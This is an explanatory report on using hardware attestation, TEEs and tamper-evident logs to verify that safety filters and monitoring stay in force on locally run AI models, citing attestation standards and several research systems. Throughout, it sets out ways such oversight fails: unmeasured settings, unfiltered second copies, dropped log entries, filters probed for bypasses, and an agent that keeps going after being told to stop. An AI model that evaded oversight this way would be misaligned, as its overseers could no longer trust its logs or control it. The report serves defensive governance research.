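# Can hardware attestation and secure logs verify the oversight of locally run AI models?

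## What has to be verified when a model runs on the user's own machine

A locally run AI model does its computing on hardware that its user or customer holds: a phone, a PC, a server in a company's own building. The developer who trained the model cannot see what happens there, and neither can a regulator. Two techniques from computer security might close some of that gap. In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software loaded on it, and someone elsewhere checks the signature. A secure log is a record of activity in which later tampering leaves traces. The hope is that the two together could show, from a distance, that the model ran with its safety filter on and that its log is true. (A safety filter is software that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks what some policy forbids. Many papers call it a guardrail.)

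A developer who hosts the model can oversee its use more simply, because each request passes through the developer's servers or a cloud company's, where software screens the request, runs the model, screens the answer and writes a record. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which sets the rules for its most capable models, makes 30 days the default minimum retention period. Ansari (2026) reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon in *Beyond Training* and found that all four identify their customers and can trace requests back to them.

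Some misuse can't be detected by looking at one request at a time, so there is reason to keep records even when a filter has checked every request. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* justifies its retention rule on the grounds that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, which can be connected only if the data is stored. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes much the same argument and adds the case of an AI agent that continues after its user has told it to stop.

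A developer that hosts a model does not always hold the log. Banks and hospitals often cannot let a supplier store their prompts, and both companies have begun to let customers keep the monitoring records in storage they control, while automated checks still run over those records. But each request still passes through the developer's software before reaching the model. Anthropic's real-time classifiers, for instance, apply to all traffic, including that of customers with a zero-retention agreement.

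When a model runs on a laptop, requests no longer pass through a provider's servers. The laptop's owner starts the program, can stop it, and may be able to change it. Sokhansanj (2025) notes in *Local AI Governance*, a review of the policy problem, that outsiders cannot see changes made to a model after a user downloads it. The review also reports an informal trial with a few prompts, in which hosted services refused to write election disinformation (Mistral's refused only for French elections), while models running on a MacBook generally complied. The trial compared different models, so it cannot show how much of the gap comes from missing filters. Ansari judges that fifteen of twenty mechanisms for overseeing models in use already rely on technology in commercial production, but these ratings are for hosted models, and Ansari treats local deployment as a limit on coverage.

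### A laptop offline for a week

A developer might ship a laptop assistant with three parts: the model, a filter that screens each request, and a logger. The owner then uses it offline for a week. When the laptop reconnects, it uploads a log with, say, 400 entries, three of them marked as blocked. An auditor now has to decide whether the filter screened everything the owner asked that week, and whether 400 is the right number of entries.

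During the week offline, the laptop lacks most of the safeguards that a hosted service could fall back on. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* points out that disconnected deployments cannot rely on live cloud detection, policy updates or revocation, so checking and enforcement have to happen on the device. If researchers publish a way around the filter on Wednesday, the laptop gets the fix on Monday. An auditor who loses confidence in the laptop on Thursday has no way to send it a revocation while it is offline. The auditor receives only a delayed audit log, a record that stayed on the device for days before anyone else saw it. The log can support an investigation, but it arrives too late to stop anything that happened during the week.

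### Hashes, signatures and protected hardware

A hash is a short code computed from a file. NIST, the US standards agency, requires that the code have a fixed length and that it be infeasible to find an input that produces a given code, or two different inputs that produce the same code. Changing a line of the filter changes its hash, so an auditor who has examined the filter once can recognise it later by its hash alone.

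The holder of a secret key can use it to compute a digital signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that signature. Chen, Moody and colleagues write in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* that the recipient can use the signature to detect unauthorised changes, identify the signer, and provide evidence to a third party. A valid signature does not show that the signed statement is true, because the key holder can also sign a false one.

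A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor designed to protect code and data even from the machine's own operating system. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) describes the purpose of TEEs as protecting data in this third state, known as data in use.

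Many people own a phone that contains a TEE. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes a subsystem in iPhones and Macs that is isolated from the main processor and designed to protect sensitive data even if an attacker controls the operating system's kernel. On devices with a fingerprint sensor, only the enclave can read the stored fingerprint template. The main processor forwards the sensor's data to the enclave but cannot read it, according to Apple.

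The example illustrates the mechanism fairly well, but it makes the case for oversight look stronger than it is in two ways. A fingerprint template is much smaller than a language model. The phone's owner also wants the template to stay hidden, so the enclave protects it from thieves and malicious software, whereas a TEE that guards a safety filter may have to protect the filter from the owner.

The link between these tools is the measurement, a hash of the loaded software that the hardware computes. In remote attestation, the chip signs its measurement with an attestation key certified by a manufacturer or platform company, so that someone elsewhere can check what the chip loaded. Ansari sorts oversight mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. On the laptop, the log provides monitoring, the filter provides enforcement, and attestation provides verification, which is meant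 to give the auditor grounds for trusting the log and the filter.

### Who has to trust whom

Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that TEEs are useful where several parties have to work together but do not trust one another. A model running on a user's laptop involves four such parties.

The developer of the model and the filter wants to know that the filter ran. Since it cannot inspect the laptop, the developer has to trust the device maker's chip to report accurately what the owner did with the laptop. If the model is proprietary, the developer also relies on that chip to keep the weights (trained parameters) from being copied.

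The device maker, here including the chip company, builds the protected hardware and certifies its keys. Everyone else's checks ultimately depend on the device maker's hardware, keys and conduct, which together form the root of trust. The device maker has little need to trust the other three parties, but it must trust its own factories and whoever keeps its signing keys.

The device owner is the person under oversight, but also has reasonable worries. Sealed software on the laptop might do more than the developer admits, so the owner must trust the developer about what it does. The log may contain a week of private questions, so the owner must also trust the auditor with it.

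The auditor may be a regulator, an employer, an outside firm or the developer itself. It has to trust the device maker. It also has to trust whoever examined the filter's code and vouched for its hash, unless it did that itself.

One party can hold more than one role. A phone company that ships its own assistant is both developer and device maker, and an employer may own the laptop that an employee uses. The most important overlap here is between user and host. Gloria Z focuses mainly on cases where the user's request goes to a distant server and the TEE protects the user from the server's operator. On a laptop, the user is the operator and has physical possession of the machine. Microsoft's guidance covers hardware on a customer's premises and warns that attackers there may have physical access. But it describes attestation as evidence for customers, model publishers and system integrators,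 not for a regulator checking on the customer.

### Five premises

Five things must be true for the auditor to conclude that the filter screened all use of the model during the week and that the log records all of it.

1. The report comes from genuine, unbroken hardware. Anyone who obtains an attestation key, or the power to certify one, can in principle sign reports about software that no chip ever loaded. Gloria Z considers the origin of these keys the hardest part of the technology to accept, because trust in them comes down to a handful of companies such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA.

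2. The report covers all the software that decides what the filter does. The filter program is only part of this. Many filters are themselves small models, with their own weights, and somewhere there is a setting for how suspicious a request must be before the filter blocks it. If the measurement leaves that setting out, the filter can become useless while its hash stays the same. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits, in an audit of WhatsApp's design for private AI processing, put heavy emphasis on omissions of this sort. Microsoft makes a related point about models and data: an approved system can still load a poisoned file.

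3. Every request passes through the filter and the logger. A program can sit in memory, correctly measured, and never run. The assistant's own window might send each request through the filter while some other program on the laptop reaches the model directly.

4. Nobody can alter or drop log entries unnoticed before the audit. The log spends seven days on a disk that belongs to the person it describes. Dropped entries are the more awkward problem, since an altered entry at least gives the auditor something to check, whereas a missing one leaves nothing behind unless the log's design makes the gap show.

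5. The model is not also run where none of this applies. The owner may have a second copy on a desktop at home. Gloria Z describes the data-centre version, in which the operator starts another virtual machine next to the attested one, with a different model or with no monitoring. The two are isolated from each other, so the report on one contains nothing about its neighbour. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, a second copy is a download away. The filter is usually a separate program, and the model runs just as well without it.

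Most of the premises depend on one another. A complete measurement is of little use if the key that signed it has leaked, and premise 3 requires premise 2 because it depends largely on how the measured software is built. Premise 5 is separate because the laptop's report covers only the laptop. Evidence about other machines has to come from elsewhere, such as control over who receives the weights.

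Premises 3, 4 and 5 can also each fail in a way that leaves the record true but incomplete. The auditor needs a complete record, meaning one that contains everything the model did. A request may be missing because it never reached the logger, because someone removed the entry on Saturday, or because the owner typed it into the desktop at home. In all these cases the auditor may receive the same 400 entries in good order. The damage differs, though. If only premise 4 fails, the filter still screened every request on the laptop, but the auditor loses the history, including any pattern visible only across many requests.

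### Installed, applied, working

The claim that a laptop "has a safety filter" could mean that the filter is installed, that it was applied to a particular request, or that it works. The filter is installed if its files are on the machine and the hardware measured them when they loaded. It was applied if the request went through it and the software acted on the result. It works if it blocks what the policy forbids and lets the rest through. A measurement is evidence of installation. To show that the filter was applied, the auditor needs either a record tied to the individual request or a convincing argument that the measured software leaves no other route to the model. Only testing can show that the filter works, and none of the five premises addresses whether it does.

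*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives users of an online AI agent evidence that a filter was applied to each response. Without it, users have only the developer's word that the filter is on. The system runs on a cloud server, where a trusted execution environment (TEE) signs a document for each response containing hashes of the request, the response, and the program that includes the filter. Users can check this document offline.

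The same paper also measured the filters' accuracy. Llama Guard 3, an openly available filter model, caught 54% of the unsafe examples in a set of chat messages, and 59% of the messages it flagged were actually unsafe. With that detection rate, even if an auditor had perfect proof that this filter screened all 400 of the week's requests, nearly half of any unsafe ones would still have got through. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their proof as a proof of safety.

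Their scheme requires the filter to be open source, so that anyone can compute the expected hash and read the code. They also point out that a dishonest developer can then study the filter and look for inputs that get past it. The laptop's owner could do the same, and would have a week to practise. If premises 3 and 4 hold, the failed attempts will at least be in the log on Monday, unless the owner practised on another copy of the filter, which is easy to do because the filter is open source.

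## What a remote attestation proves

The auditor of the offline laptop receives a signature from a chip and wants to draw a conclusion about a safety filter. Remote attestation connects the signature to that conclusion through a series of checks, each of which rules out a particular failure. In January 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, issued RFC 9334, a non-binding informational document that gives these checks a common vocabulary.

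*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the parties by role. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign. A reference value provider supplies the measurements that count as good.

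In the running example, the laptop is the attester, its maker is the endorser, and the developer supplies the reference values for the filter and the logger. The auditor can be both verifier and relying party, or it can leave verification to a separate service and act only on the verdict. Using a service adds one more company to trust.

### How the laptop makes a report

The first step, before the laptop is sold, is to give its chip an attestation key. Either the manufacturer generates the key and copies it into the chip, or the chip generates its own key and the manufacturer certifies the public half. Copying is riskier because the manufacturer has to guard every secret key. When the chip generates the key, the secret never leaves it, but the manufacturer must still avoid certifying a public key that an attacker has inserted. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*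 states that phones that launch with Android 16 support only a newer scheme, which does not program keys directly onto the device.

Measurement begins when the laptop starts. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system) before running it. The bootloader then hashes the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can hash the assistant, its filter and its logger. Each stage hashes the next before starting it, so a tampered stage runs only after its hash has been recorded.

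Chips commonly record startup measurements in a register that software can extend but not overwrite. Each new value, *m*, is a hash of the old value and the latest measurement, so a program that starts later cannot erase the record of one that started earlier. Nothing measures the read-only code that runs first, so the auditor has to trust the manufacturer's account of it.

The auditor then sends the laptop an unpredictable random number *n*, known as a nonce. The assistant can also tie the report to one particular exchange. If the user's input was *x* and the model's response was *r*, the assistant computes the commitment *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), in the notation of Jin and colleagues. The chip signs everything together:

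σ = Sign(*m*, *d*, *n*)

The hardware computes *m*, but the assistant supplies *d*, and the chip signs whatever bytes it receives. According to enclaive's *Attestation Report*, the field for *d* in Intel's server version is 64 bytes long, enough for one or two hashes but far too small for a conversation. So *d* is evidence about *x* and *r* only if the auditor knows from reading the code behind *m* that the program computes *d* from the real input and response.

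Signing is quick enough to do for every response. On a cloud server, Jin and colleagues generated a signed document in about 98 milliseconds and verified it in 5.

### What each check catches

The auditor first checks the signature and the certificates behind it. The laptop's key comes with a certificate that another key signed, and so on up to a root certificate that the manufacturer publishes. If every signature is valid, the manufacturer certified the signing key, directly or through an intermediary. When Jin and colleagues changed a random byte of a signed document, the signature check failed in all 100 trials.

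The root certificate matters because a fake attestation can otherwise look genuine. Google explains that some older Android phones lack hardware attestation but still produce certificates in the usual format. The phones sign these certificates with a key published in Android's source code, so anyone could have made them. Google also tells developers to verify certificates on a separate server, since a compromised phone could falsely report that it passed.

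A valid chain shows that a genuine laptop signed the report, but not which one. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of an employer that wants to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy machine from the same factory. The auditor's problem is worse because an owner with two laptops could use the compliant one to produce the report. The auditor therefore needs to have recorded the audited laptop's key in advance.

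Signing reports with a unique key reduces privacy, since anyone who collects the reports can link them. An alternative is direct anonymous attestation, in which a device shows only that it belongs to a large group. This would protect the owner from tracking, but the auditor would be unable to tell the two laptops apart.

If the report contains the right random number *n*, the chip signed it after the auditor sent the challenge, so the owner cannot be replaying an earlier report. But the number shows only that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the signed values may be much older, for example if the device stored its start-up measurements until it had a network connection.

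To check the commitment, the auditor computes Hash(*x*, *r*) from the text in the log and compares it with *d*. A mismatch means the logged text differs from what the program committed to. Jin and colleagues altered the response in 100 trials and caught the change every time.

The auditor also compares *m* with the reference value. A match shows that the chip loaded the software from which the reference value was computed. Jin and colleagues changed a line of the filter's code in each of ten trials, and *m* never matched.

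None of these checks exposes a forger who has a leaked key, so the auditor also consults a revocation list. Reports forged with the key will pass until it is on the list. Google typically adds a leaked key to its list within several days of discovering the leak. It may take longer, and Google says the timing depends partly on the number of affected devices.

Firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip) needs a similar check, because a genuine chip may be running an outdated version with a security flaw that its maker has since patched. AMD's server processors derive their signing key from a secret unique to the chip and from the version numbers of its firmware and microcode, according to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* shows a tool comparing the versions in the certificate with those in the report.

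Intel publishes its revocation lists and firmware data for verifiers to download, and Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* lists this material as valid for 30 days. An auditor with a month-old copy could accept a key that Intel revoked three weeks ago.

Delaying the audit helps here because the auditor checks the laptop's evidence against the revocation list from the second Monday, so a leak that Google or Intel discovered on Thursday is taken into account. The firmware rule is harder to apply fairly. Gloria Z argues that auditors should treat older versions as insecure as soon as a patch exists. By that standard, a laptop that was offline when the patch came out would fail even if its owner did nothing wrong.

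### A report from before the offline week

Suppose the auditor challenges the laptop on the first Monday, just before it goes offline, and every check passes. The auditor now knows that the laptop had loaded the approved assistant by then. This establishes very little about the rest of the week, because the owner can restart the machine on Tuesday with different software and Monday's report will remain valid. Birkholz and colleagues accept that a device's state can always change immediately after it produces evidence, so the verifier can only limit how old the evidence may be.

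A second challenge on the following Monday shows only what the laptop loaded at its most recent start. If the laptop ran all week without restarting, the new report covers the whole week. But the owner could have run something else from Tuesday to Sunday and then restarted the approved assistant, and *m* would be the same. To rule this out, the auditor would need a restart counter or a clock that the owner cannot change. According to Birkholz and colleagues, many TEEs have no clock of their own and cannot rely on one outside.

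The evidence is better if the laptop signs the 400 log entries during the week, with a separate *d* and σ for each. The laptop cannot get a fresh nonce for each signature because the auditor is unreachable, but it could include the same value from the first Monday in all of them. RFC 9334 allows this and calls such shared values epoch IDs. The auditor could then conclude that the approved software signed each entry at some point between the two Mondays, whatever else the laptop ran, but still could not detect requests without an entry.

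Phones have the same problem. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) built a phone app through which a person approves an AI agent's actions, and examined how long a compromise of the phone's kernel could go unnoticed. On Android, the app requests a new verdict from Google with every approval, but the phone measures its system only at start-up, so an attacker who takes over the kernel later stays hidden until the next restart. Apple issues its attestation only once, so on an iPhone a compromise could go unnoticed at any time after the user enrolled. Google's servers sign the Android verdicts, so a phone that is offline for a week presumably couldn't get new ones during that time.

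### Boot checks, keys, apps and virtual machines

Product descriptions often use "attestation" loosely, but secure boot is not attestation. With secure boot, the firmware refuses to start a bootloader without a valid signature. On a laptop with secure boot alone, this protection would stop a modified kernel from running, but an outside auditor would have no evidence of what ran. Measured boot lets any software start and records its hash, so with measured boot alone the modified kernel would run and the auditor would see the difference in *m*.

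Key attestation is a signed statement about a key, such as whether it is stored in protected hardware and who may use it. App attestation identifies a single program as a genuine copy. When a server attests a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), the measurement can cover the kernel, model, filter and logger together.

Apple and Google do not give the auditor a hash of the app's code to compare. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* lists what a server should check in App Attest, Apple's attestation system for apps. The list includes a hash of the app's identifier, the app's version, whether it came from the App Store or another route, and a counter that must rise with each signature. An auditor who has reviewed version 2.1 of an assistant therefore depends on Apple's distribution system to ensure that the copy on the phone is the reviewed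 one. Google's equivalent, Play Integrity, compares the app with the copy on Google Play, so the auditor depends on Google in the same way.

App Attest also provides no information about whether the iPhone's operating system is intact, as Breckenridge and colleagues point out. A service that relies on it has to assume, without being able to verify it, that the owner has not jailbroken the phone (removed Apple's restrictions). For Macs, Apple adds the condition that the server should trust a key only if its access policy corresponds to full security mode and System Integrity Protection, which guards system files. Apple also offers developers a fraud metric based on the number of attested keys on a device, because a single compromised device could be used to attest many altered copies of an app.

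Servers provide much more detail. With Intel TDX, the processor produces a report on the virtual machine and protects it with a key that only the processor holds, so outsiders cannot check it. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small protected program on the same server, the quoting enclave, checks the report and signs a version that outsiders can check. The signed version, called a quote, includes measurements of the virtual machine's initial contents and of the Intel module that isolates it. AMD's SEV-SNP report contains similar information, including the host's security configuration and the virtual machine's launch configuration, according to IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024).

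Both companies designed these systems for customers who do not trust a cloud provider. In AMD's threat model, which Powell (2022) presented to Linux developers in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, the provider may try to read or alter the customer's data but will keep the machine running. When a company runs the server in its own building, it is both the host and the party under oversight. It can switch off the attested virtual machine at any time, and checking σ does not prevent this.

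A graphics processor (GPU) needs a separate attestation because it is a separate device with its own memory. NVIDIA's H100 measures and attests its boot code, its firmware and whether it is in confidential mode. Chantasantitam and colleagues note that the virtual machine has to request this evidence itself, because it cannot otherwise determine what sort of GPU the host has connected. IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* lists the reference values that NVIDIA publishes. These cover drivers and the firmware of GPUs and network equipment, so they do not identify a language model or a filter.

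NVIDIA also runs the service that checks a GPU's evidence. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the service compares the evidence with reference values that NVIDIA hosts and returns a signed result. An auditor who uses it relies on a single company as endorser, reference value provider and verifier, as RFC 9334 defines those roles.

| System | What it states | What it leaves unstated | Source |
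|---|---|---|---|
| Android key attestation | The key is in protected hardware; its permitted uses; the app that created it; the boot state at that time | What the app does; any compromise after the key's creation | Google; Breckenridge and colleagues |
| Play Integrity | Certified device, locked bootloader, unmodified system image; app matches the Google Play copy | Compromise of the kernel since the last start | Breckenridge and colleagues |
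| Apple App Attest | Genuine copy of a named app; its version and distribution route | A hash of the app's code; on iPhones, the state of the operating system | Apple; Breckenridge and colleagues |
| Intel TDX | Initial contents of a virtual machine; the isolating module; firmware level | Later behaviour; other virtual machines on the server; the GPU, unless the machine adds its report | Intel; Chantasantitam and colleagues |
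| AMD SEV-SNP | Launch configuration of a virtual machine; host security settings; firmware versions | Later behaviour; other virtual machines; the GPU | IETF; AWS |
| NVIDIA H100 | GPU boot code, firmware and confidential mode | The model, the filter and the requests | Chantasantitam and colleagues |

The virtual-machine systems best suit a filter that runs beside a model, because their measurement can include everything that matters. But Intel and AMD sell them as server features, so they suit an on-site server better than a laptop. This doesn't settle whether a phone or PC can protect a whole model.

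### What the software did after loading

All of these systems measure software at about the time it loads, so a program can start correctly and go wrong later without changing *m*. Gloria Z gives the example of an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw in a running virtual machine and then swaps a shared library or edits a configuration file.

The system that Jin and colleagues built deliberately leaves the developer's private AI agent out of the measurement to keep it secret. It measures the filter and the program around it, then loads the agent. If the measured program has a flaw that lets the agent run commands inside the protected area, the agent can bypass the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing only text prompts to be loaded after the measurement, because prompts cannot execute by themselves.

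The measurement can extend somewhat later into start-up. Gloria Z describes how Tinfoil, which sells private AI services, includes a small boot program in the measured image. This program enforces a configuration file, collects the GPUs' attestations, and adds the results to what the hardware signs. The auditor then learns about the end of start-up as well as the beginning, but not about what happens afterward.

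An attacker who controls the running program also controls what it sends to the chip, and can obtain a valid signature on a false *d*. A commitment to each exchange therefore doesn't solve the problem, even though the program computes *d* while it is running. The auditor can conclude only that if the software behind *m* ran unaltered, then *x* and *r* went through whatever steps its code prescribes. It is easier to believe that a small program with few ways for an attacker to get in ran unaltered than that a full operating system with a web browser did.

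Formal proofs of attestation protocols still depend on assumptions about the hardware. Chantasantitam and colleagues used Tamarin, a tool for checking security protocols, to verify their attestation protocol against an attacker who controls the host machine and the network. They assume that the processor and its isolating module work correctly, and they exclude side channels (leaks through timing and other physical effects) and physical attacks. These exclusions are reasonable for a locked data centre, but a laptop's owner has physical access to the machine and could attempt a physical attack.

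### From a matching hash to reviewed code

A matching *m* is only as informative as the reference value it matches. The auditor's experts read source code, but the chip measures the program built from that code. If the developer builds the program and publishes the hash, the auditor still relies on the developer's word that the program was built from the code the experts read.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) separates assurance about the source code from assurance about the binary (the finished program). An attacker who compromises the build machine could add code that no reviewer sees, and so could the party that controls the build. The paper cites a 2016 conference talk which showed that build tools for Intel's earlier enclaves were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have planted malware in them.

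The most convincing remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who starts from the same source code gets exactly the same file. The auditor builds the assistant independently, computes the hash, and compares it with *m*. This works only if every stage is reproducible. The stages usually include compiling the program, packing it into a container with its libraries, and turning the container into an image that the hardware can measure. A date stamp added at any stage would change the hash.

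Gloria Z reports that full reproducibility is still not the norm. Many developers instead use a trusted builder such as GitHub Actions, which compiles the code on its own servers and signs a statement about where the file came from. The developer then no longer controls the build, but the auditor also has to trust the company that runs the builder. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also mention using analysis tools to compare the binary with the source code, or adopting a program that a third party has already built and checked.

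None of this requires the developer to publish the filter. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a "shared-source" arrangement, in which only the parties concerned can inspect the code. A laptop owner who isn't one of those parties still has to trust the auditor's account of what the software does.

Model weights are even harder to evaluate, because they have no source code for a reviewer to read. This also applies to the filter if it is a small model. A matching hash shows that the weights on the laptop are the ones somebody tested, so the auditor learns only what those tests revealed about them.

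Each update to the filter changes its hash and requires a new build and a new review. A developer who responds quickly to jailbreaks may release an update every week, and the auditor then has to keep pace or trust the developer's list of approved hashes.

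## Whether an attested safety filter was applied to every request

Even if the auditor has reviewed the current build of the filter and the laptop's measurement matches it, premise 3 also requires the auditor to argue that the measured program is the only way to reach the model and that it never skips the filter. This argument fails if a setting outside the measurement changes what the program does, or if the owner also runs the model in another program on the same laptop.

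### A public filter around a private agent

Jin and colleagues make this kind of argument for an AI agent in Amazon's cloud. The agent uses OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model operate tools and answer messages on a developer's behalf. Users cannot inspect the private agent to check that it calls a filter, so the researchers put the filter between the agent and its language model, in a program whose code anyone can read.

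When the protected environment (Amazon calls it an enclave) starts, a script isolates it from the network, sets up proxies for the connections it needs, and launches a small local server. The agent is configured to use this server as its only language model. The server runs the filter on inputs, tool calls and outputs, and gets its answers from an outside model (GPT-5.1 in the experiments). The enclave's measurement covers the script, the server and the filter's configuration. A reader of the public code can therefore confirm that the agent has no unfiltered route to the model, as long as the agent cannot run commands that interfere with the server.

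In their tampering tests, Jin and colleagues altered only things that a hash or signature covers, and did not try to get an unfiltered answer out of correctly measured software. Premise 3 has to rule out that failure.

The filters and the agent took 25 to 38% longer to run in the enclave. Llama Guard 3, for example, needed 547 milliseconds per check instead of 421, and the agent took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1 to respond to the same messages. The enclave also required a server that cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one, mainly because all the filter's software has to sit in memory.

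The experiment is hard to transfer to a laptop because Jin and colleagues trust AWS to measure the code correctly and to guard the signing keys. That is reasonable when AWS owns the machine and the developer under suspicion only rents it, but no third party has that kind of control over a laptop its user owns.

The experiment also relied on outside services for all its model calls, including those to Llama Guard. The enclave's measurement therefore covers the code that sends a message to the filter and acts on the reply, but not the filter model's weights. The program can check that it has reached the genuine service, and Jin and colleagues let the verifier decide whether to trust that service. An offline laptop would have to run both models itself, and the experiment did not measure how long that would take.

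### One answer or all of them

The enclave can sign a document for every response, but in the researchers' demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, users get a proof only when they ask for one or when the agent offers one because a question seems important. The signed document covers the answer but not the question. A user can therefore confirm that the filter screened a piece of investment advice, but anyone who later receives the advice and its proof cannot verify what the user asked.

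Proof on request works for a user who already has the answer and can treat a missing proof as a warning. The laptop's auditor doesn't see the answers. If the owner gets an answer from an unfiltered copy of the model, only the owner sees it, and the owner has no reason to ask for a proof.

A more recent design, *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026), records every decision, including refusals. It was built for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised trials of AI systems that the EU's AI Act provides for. For each prompt, KNOX generates a manifest of the expected tool calls, the system calls those tools may make, the applicable regulations, and the stopping conditions. A monitor inside the protected environment checks each tool call against the manifest before the agent carries it out, and blocks any call that does not match. KNOX records these verdicts in a numbered, hash-chained log that several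 regulators can check independently. On a server with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100, attestation added less than 1% overhead.

KNOX comes closer to premise 3 than a proof on request does, but it addresses a different opponent. Duddu and colleagues assume an honest user and an attacker who plants instructions in web pages or other outside material that the agent reads. They exclude physical attacks. The manifest follows from the user's prompt, so if the laptop's owner asked for something harmful, the tool calls needed to do it might well count as expected. The main obstacle would then be the regulation check, which in the prototype uses a language model to judge compliance with two privacy laws, the EU's GDPR and the American HIPAA. The monitor also examines only tool calls, so it would not check a harmful answer that the model writes out.

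### How often the filter is right

Besides Llama Guard 3, Jin and colleagues measured the accuracy of a second filter, the fact-checking tool Loki, on factual questions.

| Filter | Category | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Safe | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Loki | Non-factual | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Loki | Factual | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

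Source: Jin and colleagues

Recall is the share of messages in a category that the filter recognises, and precision is the share of its verdicts for that category that are correct. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. Llama Guard also wrongly flagged 11% of the safe messages. At that rate it would have flagged about 44 of 400 harmless requests, but the laptop's log shows only three blocks in all. The owner's requests may have been easier to classify than the test messages, or somebody may have changed the filter's settings so that it rarely blocks anything. An auditor could not tell which explanation is right from a proof that the filter ran, unless the proof also covered those settings.

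Jin and colleagues warn that the proof does not establish safety. In their example, the developer of a financial news agent has found inputs that defeat the filter, so the agent can show a valid proof with every piece of bad advice. They propose that verifiers accept proofs only for filters that researchers regard as best practice, based on shared benchmarks and adversarial testing, because casual users will not evaluate a filter themselves. The hardware plays no part in this assessment of quality.

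### Certifying the model instead

An auditor could ask for evidence about the model rather than the filter. If a model's training makes it refuse harmful requests, there is no separate filter to skip. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for verifying that a running model is the one that received a given score on a safety benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring method. The protocol is meant for cases where the developer will not share the weights and the auditor will not share the test.

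In the protocol's optional first step, an enclave compresses the model and signs the hashes of the original and compressed versions. For the audit, a fresh enclave creates a key pair and attests to the public key. The developer uses that key to send the encrypted weights, and the auditor uses it to send the test code and prompts. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, signs a statement that binds the hashes of the model and the test to the result, and publishes the statement in a public log. When a user later opens a session, another enclave fetches the statement, hashes the weights that the developer has loaded, and aborts if the hashes differ. Every answer comes with an attestation that links it to the model, the test result and the prompt.

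Schnabl and colleagues tried this with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, in an AWS enclave without a GPU. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On the toxicity benchmark, the compressed model failed 2.4% of the time and an uncompressed one on a GPU failed 2.6% of the time, a difference of about one answer in 500. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly and the uncompressed one 58.9%, a much larger gap. These gaps matter because the protocol lets a developer deploy the full model based on an audit of the compressed one.

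The paper reports that generating 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary CPU server and $0.12 on a GPU. At those prices, the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the CPU server and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the GPU comparison as 21.7 times, but that is the ratio of the CPU server's cost to the GPU's. The enclave was also slow, generating under two tokens per second.

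Most of this overhead comes from running without a GPU, and newer hardware has largely removed the problem on servers. Chantasantitam and colleagues measured an overhead of less than 11% for common operations on Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100. Their baseline was the same protected machine without the extra measurements, so the figure excludes any overhead from the protection itself. Their system can also attest benchmark evaluations and single answers.

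The model's certificate would show the laptop's auditor that the loaded weights had given toxic answers to 2.4% of the test prompts, which the auditor chose beforehand. Because that score is an average over those prompts, it would be no evidence that the model refused a particular later request. A proof of the filter's execution would show that the filter screened that request, but not how good the filter is.

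Any fine-tuning changes the hash of the weights, so the developer has to repeat the audit. A new system prompt or new tools can also change how the model behaves, but they leave the hash the same. With proof-of-guardrail, the developer can revise the agent as often as it likes while keeping the same filter, which Jin and colleagues count as an advantage.

### Settings that the measurement leaves out

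The best public evidence on incomplete measurement comes from WhatsApp's Private Processing service, which runs AI features such as message summaries on Meta's servers. The features run inside virtual machines that are supposed to keep messages secret even from Meta, and a user's phone checks an attestation before it sends anything. Like the laptop assistant, the service uses a separate model to check the main model's answers. This model, called Output Guard, checks their quality and runs in its own protected virtual machine.

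Meta hired Trail of Bits to examine the service before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 issues, eight of high severity, after 12 engineer-weeks with full access to the source code.

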